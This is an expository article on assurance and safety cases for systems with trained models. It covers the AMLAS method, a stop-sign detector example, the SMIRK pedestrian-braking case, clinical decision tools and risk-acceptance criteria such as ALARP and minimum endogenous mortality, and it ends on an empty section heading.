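# Assurance cases for learned systems: acceptable risk and the confidence stakeholders need

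## What an assurance case is

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use and environment. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms in Britain have written safety cases for decades, usually because regulators required one before they could operate. Developers of systems that contain trained models, such as self-driving cars and tools for medical diagnosis, have begun to write them too. The form of the argument is well established, but it does not settle how much risk is acceptable or how sure anyone must be that the risk is that low. Both questions are harder to answer for systems that contain trained models.

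### The parts of a case

*Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, defines an assurance case as a "reasoned, auditable artefact" that supports a top-level claim and includes the argumentation, evidence and explicit assumptions. The definition comes from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) add that the purpose is to give assurance to another party. This matters because evidence that satisfies one reader may not convince another.

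A claim is a true-or-false statement that the argument is meant to support. The decision depends on the top claim, which is supported by subclaims. Evidence is the recorded material at the bottom of the case, such as test results or design records. The argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence and subclaims to a claim. Context sets the scope within which the claim is meant to hold. An assumption is something the authors take as true without supporting it. A sideclaim states the conditions under which a step of the argument is sound.

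Take an invented example, a shuttle bus that drives itself around a university campus and uses a camera and a trained detector to find stop signs. A fragment of its case might have five nodes:

- Claim: the detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the stop signs on the route.
- Context: the shuttle runs only on the campus loop, in daylight, at up to 25 km/h.
- Evidence: in a test on 1,000 photographs of stop signs, the detector missed 5.
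- Sideclaim: the photographs are a fair sample of what the camera will meet on the loop.
- Assumption: the university keeps its signs upright and clear of branches.

The argument connects the test result, 5 misses in 1,000 photographs, to a claim about signs that nobody has photographed yet. A critic can accept the result and still reject the claim, for instance because all the photographs were taken in June. Engineers call a specific reason for doubt like this a defeater.

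Sideclaims are easy to leave out because they often look too obvious to write down. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives an example from aircraft. An engineer argues that some element is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between the two. This step is conclusive once the engineer states and establishes the sideclaim that the element has no other operating modes. Until then it is only plausible, and a reviewer may never think to ask about a fourth mode.

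Real cases have far more than five nodes and are hard to follow in prose, so most authors draw them as diagrams. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, shows claims as "goals", evidence as "solutions" and the ways of breaking a goal down as "strategies", with separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. The claims-arguments-evidence notation (CAE), from the British consultancy Adelard, produces a similar diagram but emphasizes the written justification of each step more. Its guidance also lists the "side conditions" that common steps need, which are the nearest thing in either notation to sideclaims. Rushby considers the two notations closely related and criticizes both for leaving parts of their meaning undefined, so that two readers can interpret the same assumption differently.

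### Where the method came from

The practice began in the British nuclear industry. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, which set up a licensing scheme and required a safety case (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, 2016). The conditions that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches to each site licence still require the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to review it periodically.

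Those early cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. According to Rushby, the explicit argument was added later because of software. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for safety-critical functions, including emergency shutdown. The engineers working on the safety case found they had no good way to fit computer systems into it, so they required an argument explaining how the evidence met the safety goals. During the 1990s, practitioners also asked for the argument to have a visible structure, because reviewers were having to extract it from the prose.

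Meanwhile the approach spread, often after accidents. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens had argued that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods open. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, which killed 167 people, led to a public inquiry and then to compulsory safety cases offshore. Rail followed in 1994, as privatisation split the network among many companies, and the Ministry of Defence made safety cases part of its procurement in the mid-1990s. In civil aviation, air traffic services adopted them, but aircraft certification still used older methods when Sujan and colleagues reviewed the field. The US Food and Drug Administration asks for safety cases from makers of infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs to patients at a controlled rate.

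### How a case differs from a checklist, a test report and a proof

The older route to approval is compliance with a standard. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but does not explain why these are enough. Rushby tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind one group of them, which concerns whether a program's high-level requirements match the requirements of the aircraft system. Two objectives in this group had an obvious purpose. They require that everything in the system requirements appear correctly in the software requirements and that nothing extraneous appear there. One of the other five requires that the software requirements be verifiable, which Rushby interpreted as a way to raise confidence in the checks on the first two. In an assurance case, the developer would have had to write that reasoning down.

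Checklists can work extremely well. Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, as opposed to faulty requirements. But checklists are based on experience with earlier systems, which a new technology does not yet have. The committee that wrote the DO-178C guidelines acknowledged this limitation by naming an assurance case as one way to justify a method the guidelines do not cover. Safety cases can also be treated like checklists. An official review of the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, found that work on its safety case had encouraged a "tick-box" attitude.

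A test report is evidence. In the shuttle example, it records that the detector missed 5 photographs out of 1,000. The argument has to connect those photographs to the campus loop on a wet morning in November, because the report does not.

An assurance case cannot be as strong as a proof, because engineers cannot test every path through a program of even moderate size and never know everything about the environment a system will meet. True premises guarantee the conclusion of a deductive argument, but most assurance cases are inductive, meaning that their premises only make the conclusion probable. Rushby proposes confining the doubt to the bottom of the case, where evidence supports the lowest claims, and making every step above that deductive. He calls the proposal radical and says its feasibility remains to be seen. Logicians have no generally agreed method for grading inductive arguments,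 so reviewers of assurance cases rely on judgement.

### Who reads the case, and what each reader decides

The developer writes the assurance case and is also its first reader, using it during development to find where evidence is thin and whether the design needs to change, and later to decide whether to release the system. Authors tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, so most regimes bring in an independent assessor, who decides whether the argument is sound and is supposed to try to refute it.

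The regulator decides whether the system may operate, and can withdraw permission later. The operator, which might be a hospital, a railway company or the university in the example, decides whether to take the system into service, under what limits, and when to switch it off. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, thought the case should mainly assure the operator that its own installation is safe, and secondarily satisfy the regulator. These roles can overlap. On Britain's privatised railways, the company that controlled the track reviewed and approved the train companies' safety cases.

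Among the people exposed to the risk, a patient may refuse a treatment and a passenger may take another bus, but a pedestrian at the crossing has no choice and will probably never see the assurance case, since companies usually keep these cases confidential. *Annexe 5*, guidance on assurance cases for AI from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), proposes giving the people affected a plain summary and keeping the detailed version for experts and auditors. This is only a partial remedy, because even with a good summary, those who bear the harm depend on others to decide how much of it is tolerable.

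Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case is a document for the whole life of a system, from the start of development to decommissioning. Each reader may therefore have to revisit their decision as the system or its surroundings change.

### What changes with a learned component

In conventional software engineering, someone writes down what the program must do, and the assurance case has to show that the code does it. A learned component is one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a road-sign detector much like the one on the shuttle. The developers collect images x and label each with the right answer y, rather than writing rules for what a stop sign looks like.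 They assume that some unknown function f maps every image to its correct label, and training adjusts a model h until its outputs on the labelled images are close to those of f. The data set therefore largely takes the place of a specification, so if it contains no signs in snow, the developers have not specified how the component should handle them.

Testers also cannot list every possible input. A single frame of high-definition video has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with three colour values each, more than six million numbers. If a program takes only a speed and a distance, a tester can divide the inputs into a manageable set of ranges and try each one. But nobody knows how to divide camera images so that testers can be certain the detector behaves alike within each group.

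Errors are expected because h only approximates f. When a conventional program gives a wrong answer, engineers treat it as a defect and repair it, but a detector that misses one sign in 200 may be performing exactly as its developers expected. The claim therefore has to state how often the component errs, and in what way, rather than assert that it is correct. Paterson and colleagues describe several kinds of error. A missed stop sign can send a car into a junction at speed. A sign that the detector reads correctly but puts in the wrong place, such as one meant only for traffic leaving a motorway, can make the car brake hard on the main carriageway. For this reason, AMLAS, their method for building a safety case around such a component, starts from the hazards of the whole vehicle.

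### Risk, performance and confidence

Performance is what developers measure on the component. In the shuttle test, the component found 995 of 1,000 signs, a detection rate of 99.5%.

Risk combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be, and it depends on much more than the detector. Suppose the shuttle passes 40 stop signs a day. If it misses 0.5% of them, it will run one about every five days on average. On an empty service road, with a second sensor that brakes for obstacles, that might hurt nobody for years. Outside a primary school, without the second sensor, the same miss rate would be alarming. Paterson and colleagues likewise separate claims about a model's safety from claims about its reliability or performance, because only the safety claims need the surrounding system, the environment and the hazards to make sense.

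Confidence is the degree of belief that a claim is true, and people often express it as a probability. The claim in the example was that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the signs on the route. If every possible miss rate seemed equally plausible before the test, then 5 misses in 1,000 make that claim about 93% likely. If the developer had used only 200 photographs and seen 1 miss, the measured performance would have been the same 99.5%, but the confidence would have been about 60%. Both figures assume the sideclaim that the photographs are a fair sample. Someone who doubts the sideclaim should be less than 93% confident, and another thousand photographs from the same week in June should not reduce that doubt.

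People can easily confuse "99.5% accurate" with "99.5% sure that it is safe", and the layout of a typical case does little to prevent this. SCSC therefore advises writing separate but linked arguments about the risk the system poses, the reasons to believe the risk argument, and, where it applies, conformance with a standard. The working group finds that mixing these arguments tends to produce long, rambling cases in which reviewers lose sight of the weak parts. The standard's definition of a claim reflects the same division, since it requires limits on both the value of a property and the uncertainty about that value.

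That uncertainty comes in two kinds. Uncertainty about the world, often called aleatory, would remain even if everyone knew the true rates exactly. An example is whether a lorry will hide the sign this afternoon. Uncertainty about our knowledge, often called epistemic, comes from not knowing the true rates. In the statement "93% confident that the miss rate is below 1%", the 1% is about the world and the 93% is about our knowledge. More testing can narrow the doubt about the miss rate, but it will not make the lorry any less likely to park there. To reduce the risk from a hidden sign, the operator needs a second camera or a lower speed.

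The two are harder to separate for a trained detector. Once its parameters are fixed, the detector always gives the same output for the same image, so the chance in its miss rate comes from which images turn up on the route. If the university reroutes the shuttle, or the trees lose their leaves, the miss rate can change even though the model has not. The 93% was confidence in a claim about the route as it was before the change.

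## Building the argument for a learned component

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is the University of York's method for learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages that run alongside ordinary development. In the 2025 journal version, Paterson and colleagues apply all six stages to their stop-sign detector.

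Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation that contains the general claims and blanks for the particulars. Developers fill in the blanks and attach their own documents as evidence. Patterns save work and spread good practice, though Paterson and colleagues warn that an argument copied into the wrong setting can be dangerous.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
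| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in the stated environment | Descriptions of the system, environment and component; the allocated requirements |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements written for the model are a valid translation of the allocated ones, and the model meets them | Results of expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data for developing and testing the model are sufficient | Justification of the data requirements; a log of how the team produced the data; results of checks |
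| 4. Learning | The way the developers built and chose the model is sufficient | Development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on inputs that played no part in its development | Independent test results, sometimes with formal proofs; a justification of the test data |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets the allocated requirements inside the real system | Log of assumptions; check of the hardware and software; integration test results |

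The scoping claim divides into one part about development and one about deployment. Within development, the verification results directly support the claim that the model meets its requirements. The data and learning arguments give reasons for confidence in that claim, since a good test score means less if the developers trained the model on poor data or tuned it to the test. The team may also have to return to an earlier stage. For example, if the detector fails in low sun during verification, they may have to collect more images or change the requirements, and then repeat the later stages.

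### From hazards to three requirements

Scoping starts with what could go wrong on the road. Besides missing a stop sign or putting it in the wrong place, the detector may report one that is not there, and a car that stops for it may be hit from behind. From these hazards, Paterson and colleagues derive three requirements for the detector:

- It must detect any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which there is one within 80 metres.
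- The probability that it reports a stop sign where none exists must be below 1% in each frame.
- It must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

None of these mentions a machine-learning metric, because at this point the component could still be ordinary software.

The 95% figure should depend on several factors that the paper lists. The first is how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps judged against a careful and competent human driver. The others include how many stop signs the car meets in that distance, how many frames the camera captures of each sign, how many of those frames the car needs, and how far away it must start braking. But the paper gives no values for these factors and no calculation that leads to 95%.

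The missing calculation matters because its result could vary widely. At 50 km/h a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, so a camera taking ten frames a second would capture about 58 frames of the sign. If the car needed to recognise the sign in only half of them, and errors were independent between frames, a much less accurate detector would be enough. If errors came in runs, a detector that was right in 95% of frames could recognise 19 signs in every frame and miss the twentieth completely. Burton (2022) suggests in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that requirements may therefore also need to limit the number of successive errors.

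The scoping pattern includes an explicit assumption that the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle have identified the right requirements. These engineers also supply the acceptable level of risk, which AMLAS takes as an input. A reviewer who doubts the requirements or the risk level has to look in the vehicle's safety case.

### One score for three requirements

In the second stage, developers translate the requirements into quantities they can measure on a model. Hawkins and colleagues point out that developers cannot measure risk directly on a model, and that errors of the same kind can differ greatly in the harm they do. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less serious than reading it as 70 mph, but a simple accuracy score counts each as one mistake.

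For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure is used for detectors such as YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used design that draws a box around each object and attaches a label and a score. Testers compare each box with the correct box from the labelled data. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. This ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not touch. A detection counts as correct if the ratio reaches a chosen value, often 0.5.

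Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that it finds. Both depend on the score at which the system starts to accept a box, since a lower cut-off usually finds more signs but also lets in more false ones. Average precision summarises the whole trade-off. If p(r) is the precision at recall r, it is the area under the curve:

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

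Mean average precision is the mean of this area over the object classes and, in some versions, over several overlap thresholds. Stop signs are the only class here, so averaging over classes makes no difference. The paper does not state an overlap threshold, although a detector will generally score lower at 0.75 than at 0.5.

They choose this measure because it combines recall, precision and accuracy of location, which correspond roughly to the three requirements. But a detector can get a good combined score and still fail one of them. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the signs with no false boxes, and misses the other 10% at every cut-off. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and counts as 0 after that, so its average precision is exactly 0.90. It passes, yet it misses twice as many frames as the first requirement allows.

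False detections can go unnoticed in a similar way. Suppose the test set has 1,000 frames with a sign and 100 without. The detector finds 950 of the signs, which just meets the first requirement, and also reports a sign in 5 of the empty frames. Its average precision is above 0.92 regardless of how it ranks its boxes. But its false detection rate on empty frames is 5%, five times the limit, and most frames on a real journey are empty.

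Position is harder to capture, because overlap is a ratio of areas in an image and the requirement is in metres on the road. If a sign is 75 cm wide, a box of the right size can be off by 25 cm sideways, well within 1.2 metres, before the overlap falls to 0.5. But a box centred on the sign with 71% of the correct width and height also has an overlap of about 0.5. If the car judges distance from apparent size, that box will lead it to place a sign 80 metres away at about 113 metres.

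Paterson and colleagues accept that developers must justify the 0.90 by showing that it secures all three requirements. For position, they propose to calculate distances from the development images and show that a box with too little overlap also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. As worded, this check is backwards, because safety depends on every box more than 1.2 metres out also having too little overlap. The flaw weakens the example less than it might seem, because Paterson and colleagues return to the original requirements when they choose between models and again when they test the finished component.

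A second requirement for the model concerns robustness, meaning that it still performs well when conditions change. The score must hold over these ranges:

- rain and fog, each from none to high in four steps
- glare, either absent or at angles of 0, 30 or 60 degrees
- normal, bright or dark surroundings
- signs with none, 10% or 50% of their area hidden
- no damage, minor damage or severe damage

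These make 1,728 combinations, including the impossible ones. The wording does not specify whether the score must reach 0.90 in every combination or only on average across them.

Developers can validate requirements like these by asking domain experts to review them or by simulating a system that meets them and watching what happens. Paterson and colleagues describe both methods but report no results from either for the stop-sign detector.

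### Requirements for the data

Because the data largely take the place of a specification, the third stage begins with written data requirements, which AMLAS groups under four properties.

Relevance means that the data match the operating domain. For the stop-sign detector, the images must represent what the car's camera will capture and show only signs found on UK roads. In the example, the developers have images from a different camera with the same resolution and comparable performance. The images come from Germany, so the developers have to find and remove signs that do not apply in the UK. A sceptical reviewer might add that the remaining signs mostly stand on the right-hand side of the road, while British drivers mostly see theirs on the left.

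Accuracy here mainly concerns the labels. Each box must contain the whole sign, including any hidden part, so the team trains its labellers and checks a random sample of their work. Label quality can matter a lot. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by adjudication rather than majority vote.

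Balance concerns the number of examples of each kind. The requirement here is an equal number of images for every sign in the Highway Code. The team has too few images of signs warning about particular animals, so it merges those signs into one class, and it discards surplus images of speed-limit signs. The detector then no longer has to tell one animal from another, which is harmless only if the car should respond to all of them in the same way. A dataset with equal numbers per class can still be unbalanced in other ways. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for predicting acute kidney failure that doctors would use for both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from men.

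Completeness requires images of every viable combination of the listed conditions. The team finds too few images with heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. The argument then depends on the synthetic rain being close enough to real rain. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to identify the differences between simulated and real data and show that these differences do not matter for safety.

The team divides the data into three sets. Developers train and adjust models on the development data, then compare candidates on the internal test data. They never see the verification data, which other people collect to try to make the model fail. If developers could see this data, they might fix the particular failures without fixing the wider weakness behind them.

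### Choosing a model and testing it in fog

In the learning stage, developers record each important decision and the reason for it. For the stop-sign detector, they choose YOLO because others have used it successfully for driving. They start from a model already trained for an autonomous truck because they consider the scenes similar. Training involves chance, so they produce many candidate models, several of which stay within the limits on missed and false detections.

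To choose between them, the developers plot the two error rates against each other and look for Pareto optimal candidates, those that no other candidate beats on one rate without doing worse on the other. There may be several. The final choice depends on whether an extra missed frame is worse than an extra false one, which is a judgement about harm on the road. The development log should explain that judgement.

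Verification begins with difficult but realistic images, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. Fog is a particular problem for the car's sensors, so Paterson and colleagues also aim for the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver.

They propose to test this with DeepCert, a method that adds a controlled amount of fog, written ε, to each image. It can measure how performance falls as ε rises. It can also prove that fog below a given ε will not change a correct classification, but only for the images in the verification set and only for fog as the mathematical model represents it. In their plot, which is an illustration and not a measurement of a real detector, mean average precision falls below 0.90 once ε exceeds 0.5. They argue that the robustness requirement holds if fog in normal operation stays below 0.5.

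Two steps in this argument still need support. Someone has to work out what an ε of 0.5 means on a road, for instance in metres of visibility, and whether it covers the "high" fog in the list of conditions. Hawkins and colleagues make a similar point about proofs based on pixel values, from which a user can learn little about how a model will perform in rain. The comparison with a human driver also needs data on how well people spot signs in the same fog, which the plot does not include.

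Formal proofs of this kind are not yet practical for the large networks common in industry, so most of the evidence has to come from testing.

### Putting the model into the car

Deployment can change the model. In the example, the car has the computer the developers expected, but that computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the model's weights less precisely. The developers therefore repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware and check the results against the three original requirements. They also record the assumptions that must stay true in use and plan how to monitor them.

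The rest of the system can compensate for some errors. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that cannot reach its required 80% accuracy on every frame. The car acts on the majority result from a series of frames, so one bad frame does little harm. They also suggest that a car whose detector works only in daylight should measure the light and hand control to the driver when it gets too dark.

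### A complete case for pedestrian braking

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) report what they believe is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its developers. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Radar finds an object ahead, a YOLO model decides whether it is a pedestrian, and a second model rejects images that look too different from the training data. The operating domain is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case is large and includes all 34 items that AMLAS prescribes.

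Unlike the stop-sign example, SMIRK has separate limits for different errors. The detector must identify 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. False positives must not exceed 0.1% per image. The 93% figure came from the York guidance, where Hawkins and colleagues used it only as an illustration. The SMIRK team then checked in simulation that it suited their system.

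The results show why separate limits are useful. Within 80 metres, the model had an average precision of 0.99 on the verification images, but its false positive rate was 0.21%, more than twice the limit. In 1,031 images where the pedestrian was at the edge of the frame, average precision was 0.93, but the model missed 16% of these pedestrians at the cut-off in use. Both results would have been acceptable if the only requirement had been an average precision of 0.90.

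The second model reduced false positives to 0.015% but raised misses within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, which was still within the limit. In Borg and colleagues' breakdown by pedestrian type, 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses across the whole verification set were images of its only adult male, a construction worker. The filter is meant to reject unfamiliar objects, but road workers are among the people most likely to be standing in a road.

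Another requirement was that in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector should miss a pedestrian at most once. The team's test allowed 3% of sequences to fail instead of 1%. With the filter on, 2.3% failed, which met the test's limit but not the written requirement. Borg and colleagues concluded that the system had met all the requirements. Because they published the whole case, readers can find such discrepancies.

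The counts of false positives also need careful interpretation, because many of those that remained were distant children whom the model had detected but enclosed in a badly fitting box. Braking for them would have been correct. The team had to train its own members to distinguish a false positive in an image from "ghost braking", when the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. Ghost braking was also easier to avoid in the simulator than on a real road, because scenes contained only what the developers had put there, and the only objects that might be mistaken for people were simple shapes such as cones and cubes.

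In each of 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres ahead, and the car had hardly slowed from 16 metres per second when they collided. The detector worked correctly, but the requirement was to start braking when a collision was imminent, which in this case was too late to help. Only a safety case for the whole vehicle can address such collisions.

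### Clinical tools and wildfire alerts

In medicine, it can be hard to say what counts as an error. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. The system learned from past treatment records by reinforcement learning, with a reward when a patient survived for 90 days and a penalty when the patient died. There was no correct dose for each patient to compare its recommendations with.

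The team used expert opinion and published research to define four hazardous decisions:

- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid when blood pressure is low
- giving the maximum dose of vasopressor when blood pressure is high
- giving no fluid when blood pressure and central venous pressure, a rough guide to fluid volume, are both low
- giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient with normal blood pressure who has already accumulated a lot of it

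They then retrained the system with a penalty for each such decision, setting the size of the penalty by trial and error. In 984,269 data points from intensive care records, clinicians had made one of the four decisions 21,489 times. The original system recommended one 20,079 times and the retrained system 18,929 times, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

How much safer this is depends on how the hazards are defined. Doctors have no agreed threshold for low blood pressure, so Festor and colleagues repeated their comparison of the original system with clinicians over a range of thresholds. At the threshold that defined the first hazard, clinicians had left low blood pressure largely untreated in 54% of cases, and did so more often when the patient was otherwise relatively well. Some of these "unsafe" decisions were probably deliberate and reasonable. The study did not estimate how the different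 decisions would have affected patients. It also set no limit on how many hazardous recommendations would be acceptable, so although the 12% is an improvement over recorded practice, it does not show that the system met a safety target.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), a later simulation study, faced the same difficulty. The researchers designed "unsafe" advice that most clinicians would consider inappropriate and had an independent panel check it. They acknowledged that their definitions of "unsafe" could be called subjective, because sepsis treatment has no ground truth.

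A team led by one of the developers of AMLAS applied the whole method to a satellite-based wildfire alert system. According to Paterson and colleagues, the team built its argument around two hazards, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one, and explained how the work at each stage controlled them. Wildfire detection is a simpler starting point than sepsis because people can usually establish afterwards whether there was a fire.

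Clinical use of a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed hazards that the team had not identified during design. Paterson and colleagues give an example in which the tool correctly classified a case as positive but marked too little of the affected tissue on its map. A test that counted only correct diagnoses would have recorded a success, although a pathologist relying on the map might have underestimated the extent of the cancer. The scoping pattern's assumption that engineers have already identified the right requirements had turned out to be false, so the team had to go back to the hazard analysis on which the scoping stage is based.

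Cautious deployment can help find such problems before they harm anyone. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026) describes how three sites in Britain's National Health Service introduced a tool called Paige Prostate in phases. In the early phases with AI, pathologists first diagnosed each case without it and locked their report. They then looked at the tool's output and recorded any important disagreement, which had to be resolved before they authorised the final report. The study included 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them with AI assistance.

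*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (2026) also argues that frameworks such as AMLAS help to show that the AI itself is safe but do not fully address how clinicians and AI reach a diagnosis together. Hawkins and colleagues do tell developers to consider human oversight, and people's tendency to trust machines too readily, when allocating requirements. But the later stages of AMLAS concentrate on the model, so the safety argument depends heavily on how well the team that allocated the requirements anticipated what clinicians would do.

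### What the method leaves open

Paterson and colleagues accept that AMLAS is not enough without a wider safety case. They recommend combining it with guidance for whole systems, such as York's own SACE, or with standards for a particular industry, such as ISO 21448 for road vehicles. They also consider the operating domain particularly hard to describe completely on open roads, although the scoping claim depends on a complete description.

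AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples and stop training it before release. AMLAS says that reinforcement learning needs further work, so the sepsis study was already using the method beyond its main purpose. It was also not designed primarily for generative models such as large language models.

The evidence that AMLAS works is still limited. The stop-sign detector is an illustration, and the published applications mostly show that teams can follow the process. They do not compare the safety of systems built with and without AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues are conducting further case studies to find out how practical the method is and whether it produces clear safety cases.

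They also list open technical questions, including how to justify the four data properties on safety grounds, how to monitor whether the requirements and evidence remain valid in use, and how to define precise metrics for safety requirements. The stop-sign example does not resolve the last of these. Burton points out that even with a better metric than mean average precision, a failure rate measured in tests can only approximate the rate in operation, because nobody knows exactly how often each kind of input will occur.

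## Who decides what risk is acceptable

AMLAS starts after someone else has decided how much risk the whole system may pose. Hawkins and colleagues expect the target to come from domain experts or from regulation. For a team without a target, they suggest comparing the new system with an existing one, consulting existing safety standards, or asking stakeholders who know the setting well. They add that the target may be above or below current performance. A team following this advice could reach very different targets for the same system, depending on which source it used.

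### The main criteria and their hard cases

A risk acceptance criterion is the rule for deciding when the remaining risk is low enough. British safety law has long relied on keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under this rule, a developer keeps adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. Suppose a second sensor for the campus shuttle costs £20,000 and would prevent an expected 0.02 serious injuries over its life. That is £1 million per serious injury prevented, and someone has to decide whether it is too much. As sensors become cheaper, ALARP requires developers to add more of them, which makes the rule attractive in a field that changes quickly.

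The ALARP rule works badly when the best available technology is still poor. The shuttle's detector misses about 1 stop sign in 200. If nobody can build a better one, and every other safeguard costs far too much, then the risk is as low as reasonably practicable and the shuttle still runs a stop sign about every five days. Engineers therefore usually apply ALARP only below an upper limit, which has to come from outside the rule. They treat any risk above that limit as intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce.

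Other criteria compare the new system with what it replaces. GAMAB, short for the French for "overall at least as good", requires a new technical system to be at least as safe as a comparable existing one. It suits a metro line that closely resembles an earlier one. But developers often use trained models for tasks that no machine did before. The AI Clinician, for example, which recommends drug doses for sepsis, had no such predecessor, so its developers could compare it only with clinicians.

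In road transport, the usual comparison is with human drivers. A self-driving system has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm overall than they do. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) found this criterion gaining attention, partly through a German ethics commission that reported in 2017. But overall harm can fall while one group is harmed more. In a hypothetical city, crashes seriously injure 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. After self-driving cars replace human drivers, they injure 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Serious injuries have fallen by 30% overall but risen by 50% among pedestrians, many of whom never ride in the cars.

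Koopman and Widen argue that a self-driving car must meet several criteria at once. It must pose less risk than human drivers do under comparable conditions (a positive risk balance), must not shift risk onto vulnerable people, and must not drive in ways that would count as negligent. A car that is safer on average but occasionally drives through a crowd at a fire scene would fail the last criterion.

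A fixed numerical target avoids the comparison with a predecessor. The best-known example in engineering is minimum endogenous mortality (MEM). It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, by convention 2 in 10,000 a year, and allows a new technical system to add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. Such a target can rule out a system that would make a dangerous activity safer. In a country where road crashes kill 2.4 people per 100,000 a year, which is roughly Britain's rate, self-driving cars that halved the toll would still kill 1.2, so they would fail the target and the country would keep its human drivers.

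*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that all these rules need an external benchmark. This might be a death rate, a predecessor system, a group of drivers or a judgement about what further measures are feasible. Each rule specifies how the developer should use the benchmark, but someone still has to choose the benchmark.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

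Someone must also weigh different harms against each other before risk can be expressed as a single number. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that screens X-ray images for cancer. Its developers are likely to express the acceptable risk as true and false positive rates, taking into account how well human experts perform and how closely clinicians check the output.

In an invented version with 10,000 people, 100 have cancer. The tool gives each image a score, and the developers can choose a high or low cut-off for calling a patient back.

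| | Cancers missed, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 7 | 792 |
| Tool with the high cut-off | 10 | 495 |
| Tool with the low cut-off | 4 | 1,188 |

Whether the tool is "no worse than a human" depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. If one missed cancer counts as much as w false alarms, the total harm is

harm = w × (cancers missed) + (false alarms)

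The tool does less harm than the radiologists if w is below 99 with the high cut-off, or above 132 with the low cut-off. Between those values, the radiologists do less harm than either version. These rankings all come from the same test results and differ only because w changes.

Research can inform the choice of w by estimating how many patients die from late diagnosis and how many suffer complications from unnecessary biopsies. But someone still has to decide how many weeks of fear and how many unnecessary biopsies are worth one earlier diagnosis, and reasonable people will disagree. They may also have different interests. A hospital with few radiologists may prefer the high cut-off because each false alarm takes up staff time, while a manufacturer worried about lawsuits over missed cancers may prefer the low one.

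A team that maximises accuracy without discussing w has still made the decision, because maximising accuracy sets w to 1. The best policy in the example is then to call nobody back, which makes only 100 errors and is 99% accurate.

The right cut-off also depends on how common cancer is in the population. In the first group, moving from the high to the low cut-off adds about 116 false alarms for each extra cancer found. In a second group, where only 20 people in 10,000 have cancer, it adds about 580. A health service that set w at 200 should therefore use the low cut-off for the first group and the high one for the second.

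### Arguing two criteria side by side

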